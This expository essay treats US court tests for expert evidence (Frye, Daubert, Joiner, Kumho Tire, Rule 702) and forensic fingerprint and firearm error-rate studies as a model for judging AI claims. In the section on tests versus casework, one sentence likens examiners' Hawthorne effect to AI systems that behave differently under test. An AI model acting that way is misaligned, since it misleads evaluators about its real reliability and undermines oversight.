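# Court Tests for Expert Evidence as a Model for Judging AI Claims

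## How courts decide which expert evidence may be heard

Expert evidence is testimony from a witness who has specialized knowledge that the judge and jury lack. Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard. An expert may give an opinion, even about events he or she never observed, and a jury may rest its verdict on that opinion. The weakness of this arrangement is that jurors usually cannot check the opinion they must decide whether to believe, because they need experts for questions they cannot answer themselves, such as whether a drug causes birth defects.

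Courts in the United States handle expert evidence in two stages. First, the judge rules on admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the evidence at all. Lawyers call the judge the gatekeeper in this role. The side that offers the evidence, the proponent, has to justify it, and the other side, the opponent, may contest it. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury hears cross-examination and any experts the opponent calls, then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much to believe it.

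An AI claim is a conclusion that an AI system produces and that someone offers as a reason to believe or do something. It may concern a tumor, a tax return or a suspect's whereabouts. Like jurors listening to an expert, people who receive an AI claim often have to act on it without being able to check it. American judges have spent a century working out when people in that position may rely on a human expert. Their tests are a possible model for AI claims, though judges designed them for trials, where an opponent usually has a reason to object.

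### General acceptance and the Bendectin case

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled on an early lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to show the jury that he had passed a test based on blood pressure. The judges refused to allow it, holding that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" and that this one had not. Under what became known as the Frye test, judges only have to find out what the relevant specialists think, without evaluating the science themselves. The test therefore excludes sound new methods until specialists accept them, and easily admits unsound methods if everyone who practices them believes in them. Some states, including Illinois and Washington, still use it.

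The federal courts replaced the earlier test because of a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that American doctors prescribed to some 17.5 million pregnant women from 1957 to 1982. Two children whose mothers had taken the drug were born with limb reduction defects (arms, legs, fingers or toes that had not fully developed) and sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995) reprints the second opinion in the case from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In it, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that limb defects occur in fewer than one birth in 1,000, whether or not the mother took Bendectin, and that nobody knew how a chemical produces them. Experts therefore could not trace the steps by which the drug might have caused the children's injuries.

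Kozinski did not think this ruled out a claim. If 50 people who ate at the same restaurant get food poisoning that night, one can blame the food without a sample of it. The children's lawyers hoped to prove their case in a similarly indirect way, with three groups of experts. One group had reanalyzed other scientists' studies of human births and reported a statistical link that the original researchers had not found. Another relied on experiments in which Bendectin caused limb defects in animals. The third pointed out that the drug's chemical structure resembled that of other drugs under suspicion. Every published study of the question went against them, and the Food and Drug Administration continued to approve the drug. None of the children's experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

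This was an easy case under Frye. The trial judge excluded the testimony, which left the children without adequate evidence of causation and ended the suit without a trial. The Ninth Circuit agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1993. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had displaced the Frye test, because Rule 702, the rule on experts, did not mention general acceptance. Trial judges still had to make sure that scientific testimony was "not only relevant, but reliable", by examining the expert's principles and methods rather than the conclusions. The Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the Bendectin experts met this standard.

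### The Daubert factors

The Supreme Court suggested several considerations, now known as the Daubert factors, to help trial judges. The advisory committee that drafts the federal evidence rules lists five in its notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023).

Testability means that someone could show the method to be wrong. The committee contrasts a theory that others can challenge "in some objective sense" with a "subjective, conclusory approach". A handwriting examiner could meet this factor by agreeing to compare samples whose writers the testers already know. Researchers call such a trial a validation study and the known right answers the ground truth. If the examiner offers only his assurance that he can recognize a forger, others have nothing to test.

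In peer review, other specialists examine the work before a journal publishes it. Kozinski thought this would have helped in the Bendectin litigation, because reviewers might have caught glaring arithmetic errors that some experts made in related cases. But he conceded that much published research turns out to be wrong. A published paper on the method would satisfy this factor, but it would be only weak evidence that the method is reliable.

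The known or potential error rate is how often the method gives a wrong answer, which a validation study with enough cases would measure. A laboratory meets the factor on controlling standards if it has a written procedure, checks that its staff follow it, and would get much the same result from a different analyst. General acceptance, carried over from Frye, is one of the five factors. Textbooks, statements from professional bodies, and routine use by people with no stake in a lawsuit can all show it.

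A judge need not apply all five factors, and sometimes cannot. Kozinski noted that asking for an error rate makes little sense when an expert has reread other people's studies and reached a different conclusion. He also noted that the Supreme Court had not told judges how low an error rate must be, or what to conclude when only the party's own expert has tested the method.

An overall error rate doesn't show how often an examiner makes each kind of mistake. Suppose an examiner judges 300 pairs of samples, of which 100 come from the same source and 200 do not. She wrongly rejects 10 of the true matches, which are false negatives, and wrongly declares a match in 2 of the non-matches, which are false positives. Her overall error rate is 12 out of 300, or 4 percent, but her false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent, and her false positive rate is 2 out of 200, or 1 percent. In a criminal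 trial, false positives matter most to the defendant because they tie an innocent person to the crime. The overall rate also depends on how many pairs of each kind the testers included.

The 1 percent is the result of one test, and a slightly worse examiner could have had the same result by luck. Statisticians therefore report a confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. For 2 false positives in 200 cases, the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 3 percent. If the examiner had made no false positives, the bound would still be about 1.5 percent. To bring it down to 0.3 percent, she would need about 1,000 cases without a false positive.

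### Why the Bendectin evidence failed again

When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, Kozinski considered whether the experts had used a sound method and whether their testimony bore on the particular question before the court. Lawyers call the second requirement "fit."

On method, Kozinski gave most credit to research that an expert had done before becoming involved in litigation, because the expert could not have shaped it to suit a client. None of these experts had studied Bendectin and limb defects before joining the case. Peer review could have made up for that, but they had not sought it. Failing that, they had to explain exactly how they had reached their conclusions and cite an outside authority, such as a textbook or a journal article, showing that at least "a recognized minority of scientists" worked that way. They offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and their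 assurances. The weakest of them was Dr. Palmer, the only one prepared to state that Bendectin had injured these two children. He had looked at their medical records but did not explain how he had ruled out every other cause, even though most birth defects have no known cause. Kozinski excluded his testimony on method alone.

The other experts had written their statements while Frye was still the law, so they might have supported their testimony better if the court had given them another chance. Kozinski ruled that this would have made no difference, because their testimony did not fit the legal question. California law required the children to prove that Bendectin more likely than not caused their injuries. If the background rate of limb defects were one per 1,000 births and the rate among children exposed to Bendectin were 1.5 per 1,000, two of every three affected children in the exposed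 group would have had the defect anyway. The chance that the drug had injured any particular one would be one in three. More generally, if exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, and does so only by adding new cases, it accounts for a share (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed children, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than 2. None of the experts testified that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, and most said only that it was "capable of causing" birth defects.

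The threshold of 2 comes from tort law, not from standards of good science. A regulator deciding on a warning label might act on a risk that had risen by half, and the same study would then fit the question. Because fit depends on the decision being made, an expert whose method is faultless can still fail on it. Kozinski admitted that the threshold would produce some injustice, because children whom a drug had injured would lose whenever the drug less than doubled the risk. The alternative was to compensate everyone who had taken the drug and had an affected child, including the majority whom it had not harmed. He left that choice to the states.

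### Joiner and Kumho Tire

In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that an expert's methods and conclusions are hard to separate, four years after it had told judges to assess only the methods. The case concerned Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, who for years had reached into transformers full of coolant. Some of the coolant contained PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. Joiner developed lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts proposed to testify that PCBs had probably contributed to the disease.

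The experts' animal evidence came from infant mice. Researchers had injected massive, highly concentrated doses of PCBs into the animals' stomachs or abdominal cavities, and the mice had developed a different kind of tumor from Joiner's. No study had found cancer in adult mice, and one of the experts conceded that no study had shown it in any other species. The experts also relied on four studies of people. Researchers who studied workers at an Italian factory found more lung cancer deaths than expected but declined to link them to exposure at the plant. A study of workers at an American PCB plant found an increase that was not statistically significant. A study of Norwegian cable workers involved exposure to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The fourth study followed a group in Japan who had swallowed toxic rice oil in addition to being exposed to PCBs.

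Joiner's lawyers argued that animal studies are a legitimate scientific method and that the trial judge had merely disagreed with the experts' conclusion, which they said Daubert did not allow. The U.S. Supreme Court said the issue was whether these particular studies supported the experts' opinions. It wrote that conclusions and methods "are not entirely distinct from one another". A judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and need not admit one connected to the data only by the expert's word. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented from this part of the ruling. He thought it was not unscientific for experienced professionals to draw a conclusion from a whole body of studies. The majority had instead considered Joiner's studies one at a time and found each inadequate.

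The Court also decided that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, a standard under which they defer heavily to the trial judge. Two judges can therefore make opposite rulings on similar evidence, and both rulings can stand.

That left open how courts should treat experts who do not claim to be scientists. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the witness was Dennis Carlson, a mechanical engineer who had worked for ten years at the tire maker Michelin. A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out in July 1993, killing one passenger, and Carlson planned to testify that the tire was defective. He reasoned that an overloaded or underinflated tire should show at least two of four signs of abuse, such as extra wear on the shoulder or discolored sidewalls. If he found fewer than two, and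 found no rarer cause, he concluded that the tire had a defect.

The tire was at least five years old, bald in places, and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson acknowledged that it showed all four signs to some degree but judged none of them significant. Yet he could not tell from the tread whether it had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. He had formed his initial opinion from photographs and first examined the tire in person on the morning of his first deposition. The record contained no evidence that anyone else in the industry used his two-out-of-four rule.

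The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Carlson's testimony. It held that the gatekeeping duty covers every kind of expert, and that a judge may apply the Daubert factors to an engineer wherever they are reasonable measures of reliability. A judge can ask even a perfume tester who claims to distinguish 140 odors at a sniff whether others in the trade would recognize his method as acceptable. General acceptance proves little, however, when the whole discipline is unsound, as in the Court's example of astrology. The judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably tell what had happened to this particular tire, even though experienced engineers can often recognize abuse by looking at a tire and feeling it.

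### Rule 702 and the 2023 amendment

In 2000 the rulemakers wrote the substance of these cases into Rule 702. Under the present wording in the U.S. Code, a qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows the court that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact, which is where most of the Bendectin experts fell short;
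- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, as Joiner's experts' did not;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods, of which Dr. Palmer had described none;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case, which was Carlson's difficulty.

The words "more likely than not" were added to Rule 702 in 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor and the rules committee's reporter since 1996, explains why. The standard was supposed to apply all along, but judges had to piece it together from a footnote in Daubert, an earlier case and a brief remark in the committee's notes, and many missed it. When an opponent objected that an expert had too little data or had misapplied a method, these judges called it a question of weight for the jury and admitted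 the testimony. Daubert gave them some support, because the Supreme Court also wrote there that cross-examination is the traditional remedy for "shaky but admissible evidence". When the committee published its draft, a number of plaintiffs' lawyers objected that the law presumed expert testimony to be reliable, which Capra took as proof that the rule needed the change.

The amendment also reworded part (d). The old text required that the expert had applied the method reliably. Under the new text, the judge must check whether the opinion itself goes further than the method can support. The committee was mainly concerned with forensic witnesses, whom courts had allowed to declare themselves 100 percent certain of a match or to say that a method had no error rate. A flat ban on overstatement failed, partly because the Department of Justice opposed it and partly because members expected endless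 quarrels over words like "definitely". In its notes, the committee instead advised forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty where the method is subjective, and advised judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. Capra doubts that anyone can know in advance whether judges will comply.

The proponent must persuade the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be, so a method does not pass merely because it is right 51 percent of the time. Because the proponent does not have to show that the expert's conclusion is correct, two experts can use different reliable methods, reach opposite conclusions and both testify.

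Once the judge admits expert evidence, the jury decides how much weight to give it. The committee's example is an expert who has an adequate basis for an opinion but has not read every study. The jury may hear that expert, and the opponent may bring up the unread studies. The judge must also decide whether the evidence is sufficient, meaning that all the admitted evidence together would allow a reasonable jury to find for the side with the burden of proof. If it would not, the judge ends the case. An admissible study can be insufficient on its own, as when it proves that a drug is dangerous but the plaintiff cannot show that she took it. Judges do not always separate admissibility from sufficiency. In the Bendectin suits, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the children after excluding most of the expert testimony because no expert said the drug more than doubled the risk. Other courts also ruled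 against the children, but because they found much the same testimony insufficient.

### Is "scientific" the same as "reliable"?

The philosopher Susan Haack has objected that the Supreme Court in Daubert conflated being scientific with being reliable. Much scientific work is unreliable, even when qualified people do it honestly, and much knowledge outside science is reliable, such as a good mechanic's knowledge of engines. If she is right, a judge who asks whether testimony comes from "the scientific method" is using the wrong test for reliability. Haack also doubts that there is a single method that all scientists use and nobody else does. She finds it odd that the Court's account of testing drew on Karl Popper, who held that a theory's success in past tests never shows it to be true, or even probable.

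The objection applies to the language of Daubert, and more strongly to Kozinski's opinion on remand, because he took his task to be deciding what counts as "good science". It has less force against the law since Kumho Tire, in which the U.S. Supreme Court tied the standard of reliability to the rule's word "knowledge" and treated scientific knowledge as one kind among several. Engineers and chemists now face the same requirement of reliability, whether or not they call their work science.

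Part of Haack's point still holds, though. If being "scientific" is not the test, judges need another way to recognize reliability, and some Daubert factors are better guides than others. Publication and general acceptance are indirect signs that depend on how careful the reviewers and the field are. An error rate from a well-designed validation study measures reliability directly, and does so as well for a perfume tester as for a chemist. It arguably deserves more weight than the other factors, at least for methods used repeatedly on similar cases, though the law does not require judges to give it more.

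### Checking an answer and checking a method

People can sometimes check a conclusion directly. If a computer program gives 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, anyone can multiply them to check, regardless of how the program found them. If an assistant cites a termination clause on page 40 of a contract, a reader can look at that page. When nobody can check the conclusion directly, they can instead check the method that produced it: how it performed on cases with known answers, whether the present case resembles those cases, and whether the expert followed the method this time.

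Daubert tests how experts reached their conclusions. Nobody in the courtroom could find out what had stunted the children's limbs, so Judge Kozinski examined the experts' methods. He wrote that he had to assess "not the correctness of the expert's conclusions but the soundness of his methodology". Joiner loosened this slightly. A judge may now suspect a flaw in the method when an expert reaches a conclusion that no one else in the field would reach, but the judge still examines the method itself.

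Checking a method provides less information than checking its answer. It can show that a method errs in one case out of a hundred on average, but not which case will be wrong. The result also applies only to cases similar to those tested. Joiner's claim failed because it relied on studies of infant mice, which were too different from a grown man. When people can check an AI system's answer directly, they have little need for a test like Daubert. When they can't, the question is what someone would have to show about the system, and to whom, before they could reasonably rely on its answer.

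## Fingerprint and firearm comparison: what a known error rate takes

Fingerprint and firearm examiners tell juries that two marks came from the same finger or the same gun. Jurors can look at photographs of the marks, but they don't know how much similarity rules out a coincidence, so they must rely on the examiner's method. Police and prosecutors used both methods for about a century before anyone properly measured how often examiners err. The most influential review of the evidence on error rates is *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama.

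### How examiners decide

A fingerprint examiner starts with a latent print, the often smudged or partial impression left on an object. The examiner marks its features, such as places where a ridge splits in two, and compares them with a clean print from a known person, who may already be a suspect or may have come up in a computer search of a fingerprint database. The examiner then declares an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive, which means declining to decide. No common rule fixes how many features must match. Some examiners look for eight or twelve, and others use no set number.

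When a gun fires, its hard parts scratch and dent the softer metal of the bullet and the cartridge case, the shell that holds the powder. To compare these marks, firearm examiners test-fire the suspect's gun and view the results beside the crime-scene ammunition under a comparison microscope. They first check features that all guns of a model share, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. If these differ, they eliminate the gun. If they agree, they look for finer marks that come from wear and random imperfections in that one gun. The main risk is confusing these with subclass characteristics, which a factory tool leaves on a whole batch of guns. An examiner who mistakes one for the mark of a single gun may identify the wrong gun.

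The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's main body, allows an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines this as agreement so close that a different source is a "practical impossibility", and acknowledges that the judgment is subjective. PCAST called the definition circular because agreement is sufficient whenever the examiner is convinced it is.

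### Why courts did not ask for an error rate

According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people trusted fingerprints because each person's prints appeared to be unique and permanent, experienced examiners vouched for the method, and courts had long accepted it. That was enough under the Frye test, which required acceptance by the relevant field, because that field consisted mostly of people who practiced the method.

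Even if no two fingers are alike, a smudged partial print from one may look like it came from another, and a jury needs to know how often examiners make that mistake. The Justice Department nevertheless described fingerprinting in 1984 as "both infallible and feasible". A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit later testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST pointed out, he had assumed that every mistake came to light. Nobody can calculate an error rate from casework, because the correct answers are not known.

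In 2004 an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield of Portland, Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, and it was wrong. The examiner had marked seven points in the latent print and then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. In 2009 the National Research Council reported to Congress that there were too few studies to know how reliable firearm comparison was.

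### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST divided reliability into foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be accurate, repeatable (the same examiner gives the same answer again) and reproducible (different examiners give the same answer), at levels that suit the intended use. PCAST meant this to correspond to the "reliable principles and methods" of Rule 702(c). Validity as applied corresponds to Rule 702(d), which covers whether the expert applied the method reliably in the case. Examiners must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have followed it in the case, and must not claim more accuracy than the studies support. The samples in the case must also resemble those in the studies.

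PCAST ruled out any substitute for measured accuracy, including experience, certification and agreement among practitioners. This standard is stricter than the law, which lets a judge admit expert evidence without a known error rate.

Researchers can test each step of a method when the steps are exactly specified. Fingerprint and firearm examiners rely on their own judgment for the crucial steps, so PCAST asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many samples of known origin and the researchers record only their answers. It wanted studies from more than one group, with samples like those in real cases, a plan of analysis fixed in advance, and organizers with no stake in the result.

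Most firearm studies failed these requirements because they used closed sets. An examiner received bullets from ten guns, along with test shots from the same ten guns, and paired them up. Since the right gun was always present, picking the closest one gave a perfect score. In four such studies, examiners made 2 false matches in 10,230 answers. Researchers in Miami-Dade County then ran a study in which two of the fifteen questioned samples came from a gun that was not in the set. Examiners made 4 false matches in 192 conclusive answers on those two samples, a rate of 2.1 percent, which is roughly a hundred times the rate in the four closed-set studies.

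### The fingerprint studies

The first large black-box study of fingerprints grew out of the inquiries into the Mayfield error, as *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) recounts. Bradford Ulery and colleagues published it in 2011 with the FBI Laboratory. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers, and gave about 100 pairs to each of 169 examiners. To make the non-matching pairs hard, they searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.17 percent, or 1 in 604, with an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 1 in 306. They wrongly excluded true matches far more often, in about 7.5 percent of all same-finger comparisons, counting inconclusive ones in the total.

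About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again. They made no false identifications in 476 conclusive comparisons of non-matching prints, even though the researchers had included four pairs that the same examiners had falsely identified the first time. Between 85 and 90 percent of conclusive answers stayed the same.

The Miami-Dade police ran the other fingerprint study that PCAST accepted, and its results were much worse. Examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2 percent, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, such as writing an answer in the wrong place. Without those, the rate would be 0.7 percent. PCAST refused to remove them, because organizers who can discard errors after seeing the results can produce almost any rate they like. Clerical errors in real cases could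 also lead to wrongful convictions.

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, but with a false positive rate much higher than jurors would expect. Mock jurors in one experiment had guessed 1 in 5.5 million. The conclusion seems inconsistent with PCAST's own statistical appendix, which says that a reliable method's false positive rate should "certainly be less than 5 percent", because the upper bound from the Miami-Dade study was 5.4 percent.

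Later work is consistent with the FBI study. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a palm print study of 226 examiners and 12,279 decisions, in which the false positive rate was 0.7 percent and the false negative rate 9.5 percent. Examiners seem to set their thresholds to avoid false identifications, which leads to more false exclusions. Researchers have also published much on lifting prints, database searches and statistical models, but *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats this work as less relevant to whether the examiner's own decision is valid.

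### The first Ames Laboratory study

The Defense Department's forensic center was dissatisfied with closed-set studies and paid for a firearm study by the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory in Iowa with no ties to law enforcement. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. The researchers' collaborators bought 25 new Ruger SR9 pistols and fired 800 cartridges from each. The researchers then mailed 15 problems to each volunteer examiner. Each problem had one questioned cartridge case and three known cases from a single pistol, which might or might not have fired the questioned one. Five problems were true matches and ten were not, but the examiners did not know this.

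Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 returned answers. On the 1,090 true matches, they made 4 false eliminations and called 11 inconclusive. Their 2,178 answers on the non-matches were 1,421 correct eliminations, 735 inconclusives and 22 false matches.

PCAST praised the design, but found that firearm comparison fell short of foundational validity because this was the only suitable study. The error rate for firearm comparison might be as high as 1 in 46. Fingerprint comparison passed because it had more studies, although its error rates might be as high as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18.

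### Three ways to score an inconclusive

The researchers knew the right answer to every problem, and it was never "inconclusive", so the false positive rate depends on how one scores the 735 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / (22 + 1,421) | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | (22 + 735) / 2,178 | 34.8% |

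Baldwin and colleagues used the first rule. They reasoned that a gun sometimes leaves too few clear marks for anyone to decide, and that AFTE's guidelines then tell the examiner to answer "inconclusive". The examiners judged about 2.3 percent of the known cases too poorly marked to use. Scoring "inconclusive" as an error would also encourage examiners to guess. Most researchers use the same rule, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022).

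Poor marks cannot account for most of the 735 inconclusives. The same 25 pistols produced the matching and the non-matching problems, yet examiners called only 1 percent of the matches inconclusive, against 34 percent of the non-matches. Laboratory habits explain more of the inconclusives. Some participants said that the design would rule out an elimination because every pistol was the same model. As a result, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" on a non-match, while 45 did so on all ten. In this study, an inconclusive was about 33 times as common among non-matches as among matches, which made it fairly good evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns. A defendant whose gun gets an inconclusive may therefore be missing out on an elimination.

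PCAST preferred the second rule because prosecutors nearly always use conclusive answers as evidence against a defendant. Its example was a method that produced 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 trials. Under the first rule, the method's false positive rate is 1 percent, even though every match it declares is wrong.

David Faigman, a law dean who testified for the defense in a Maryland murder case, argued for the third rule. He said that examiners who know an inconclusive answer will not count against them can lower their error rate by giving one on every hard problem. He is right that the first rule rewards this, but the 34.8 percent figure is also misleading. It combines 22 answers that could help convict an innocent person with 735 that would not have identified anyone's gun. It measures how often examiners fail to clear the wrong gun, but a juror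 who has heard an examiner declare a match needs to know how often examiners wrongly declare one.

The 1.5 percent is the closest of the three for that juror, provided that examiners are as cautious at work as they were in the study. If they had called just one in ten of the 735 inconclusives a match, the error rate among conclusive answers would have been about 6 percent. In the FBI fingerprint study, the scoring rule has far less effect on the rate of false identifications, unless inconclusives count as errors. The rate is 0.15 percent if inconclusives count as correct and 0.17 percent if they are excluded. Most of the inconclusives in that study were true matches. Examiners declined to decide on 31 percent of true matches, compared with 11 percent of non-matches.

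### A second firearm study

The Ames Laboratory and the FBI then carried out the larger study that PCAST had asked for. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) describe 173 volunteers who made 20,130 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. Of these, 8,640 measured accuracy, and the rest measured whether examiners agreed with their own earlier decisions and with each other. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using steel ammunition and guns likely to share subclass marks. With inconclusives counted as correct, the false positive rate was 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. The false negative rates were 2.87 and 1.87 percent. About four in five examiners made no errors of either kind, according to *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*.

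Examiners answered "inconclusive" even more often than before, for 65 percent of the non-matching bullets and 21 percent of the matching ones. When they unknowingly received the same non-matching bullets a second time, they chose the same category in 65 percent of cases. A different examiner who received those bullets chose the same category as the first in only 31 percent. For matching bullets, the same examiner repeated the category in 79 percent of cases, and a different examiner agreed with the first in 68 percent.

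These numbers overstate the disagreement, because AFTE has three grades of inconclusive and the researchers counted a move from one grade to another as a change. When they merged categories, examiners agreed with their own earlier answers in 71 to 86 percent of cases. PCAST had failed firearm comparison because it lacked a second measurement of the false positive rate. The study supplied that measurement, but it also produced new evidence against the method's reproducibility, which PCAST required in addition to accuracy.

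### Tests and casework

All these examiners had volunteered and knew they were taking a test. People who know they are being watched may try harder, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. PCAST wanted fingerprint examiners to tell juries that the error rate in casework might be higher for this reason, and it suggested slipping test samples into ordinary casework. AI systems that behave differently under test present a similar problem. Volunteers can also drop out. In the first Ames study, 66 people enrolled but sent nothing back, and if they were weaker than average, the published error rate is too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* deals with missing answers like these.

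In casework, examiners may also learn things about the suspect that no test packet contains. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case five years earlier, but told them the prints were from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called the same prints a match, though five people are too few to measure the size of the effect. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes a more worrying possibility, that examiners require less similarity when the police seem to have a strong case. Innocent suspects would then face a higher risk of a false match, and the jury would in effect count the police's other evidence twice.

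The Justice Department thought errors were less likely in casework than in the tests, because a second examiner usually checks a match. It told PCAST that the Miami-Dade rate was unlikely to apply at the FBI Laboratory, because the lab's checks would have exposed so many errors. It also proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates, so that two people who each err once in 100 cases would make the same error once in 10,000. PCAST replied that multiplying is valid only if the examiners' errors are independent, and a pair of prints that misleads one examiner may well mislead another.

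The limited evidence gives some support to both sides. In the Miami-Dade study, a second examiner looked at 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none of them, so checking probably helps. But in many laboratories the second examiner knows the first one's decision, and nobody has measured how many errors that kind of check catches.

Practitioners' organizations were more hostile to the PCAST report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that it portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavorably. The FBI (2016) responded more mildly and agreed that forensic science must meet high standards. PCAST (2017) responded to its critics in an addendum the following January.

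### An error rate is not the chance that this match is wrong

Suppose examiners falsely match 0.1 percent of non-matching prints, and they compare a print from a crime scene with those of 10,000 people who did not leave it. They will produce about 10 false matches. If the person who did leave it is also in the group and the examiners correctly match that print, they will have about 11 matches, of which one is right. Each match therefore has about a 9 percent chance of being correct, even though the method gives the right answer for 99.9 percent of the people who did not leave the print.

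The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the probability, before the comparison, that the suspect is the source. Let *s* be the share of true matches that examiners recognize, and *f* the false positive rate. The probability that a declared match is correct is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, *p* is 1 in 10,001, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.001, which gives 9 percent. If other evidence had already made the suspect as likely as not to be the source, *p* would be one half and the same match would be 99.9 percent likely to be correct. The examiner can report *s* and *f* from validation studies, but *p* depends on the rest of the case, which is for the jury to assess. Some commentators therefore want examiners to report only the measured rates and the number of people searched, and leave jurors to combine them with the other evidence.

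When police search a fingerprint database, a computer ranks the prints and examiners look at the top candidates. This reduces the number of comparisons but selects the innocent people whose prints look most like the one from the crime scene. In an Australian experiment, fingerprint experts made 3 errors in 444 comparisons with similar prints from a database and none in 444 comparisons with random prints. An error rate measured on random pairs would therefore be too low for a suspect whom police found through a database search.

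An average also hides differences between examiners. In the first Ames study, the average false-match rate was 1 percent, but 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Those five judged about 50 non-matching problems in total, so they were wrong about 40 percent of the time. The other 213 made 2 false matches in more than 2,100 answers, or about 1 in 1,000. Baldwin and colleagues had promised the volunteers anonymity, so they could not tell any laboratory that it employed one of the five.

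It matters a great deal to a defendant which kind of examiner testifies, so PCAST's validity as applied includes rigorous proficiency tests for each examiner. Black-box studies cannot supply that information because they are designed to measure the field as a whole. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* questions whether they do even that, challenging many researchers' assumption that a study with PCAST's recommended features automatically yields an error rate for the entire discipline.

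### Abruquah v. State

Courts were slow to respond. Until 2008 most admitted firearm comparisons without difficulty, and in 2007 a federal judge in Georgia let an examiner claim "a 100% degree of certainty". After the National Research Council's criticisms, some judges forbade such claims but still let examiners declare a match. Maryland's highest court went further in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*. The opinion, by Chief Justice Fader (2023), contains one of the most detailed judicial discussions of the error-rate studies.

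In August 2012 police in Prince George's County found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. He had been shot five times. Abruquah told police that he kept two guns in the basement ceiling, a Glock pistol and a Taurus revolver. Scott McVeigh, a county firearms examiner, ruled out the Glock and compared the crime-scene bullets with two test shots from the Taurus. The trial judge barred him from claiming any level of certainty but let him testify that four bullets and a fragment had come from the Taurus. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

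While Abruquah's appeal was pending in 2020, Maryland replaced its general-acceptance test with the Daubert standard, and the trial judge had to reconsider. The state relied mainly on James Hamby, who had nearly 50 years in the field. In one of his closed-set studies, examiners had judged 10,455 bullets without a false match. Hamby also testified that he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first in casework, and he seemed to regard this as a sign of reliability. In the second Ames study, examiners who repeated another examiner's comparison without knowing the result often reached a different one. Hamby's experience may therefore show mainly that examiners tend to confirm what a colleague has already decided.

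McVeigh acknowledged under cross-examination that he did not know how Taurus made its revolvers or how many from the same production run had reached the county, so he could not say how many other guns might share the same subclass marks. As far as he knew, nobody in his laboratory had ever failed a proficiency test. Faigman, for the defense, counted inconclusives as errors and calculated that examiners in the second Ames study had been wrong on 53 percent of bullets and 44 percent of cartridge cases, about as often as someone flipping a coin would be.

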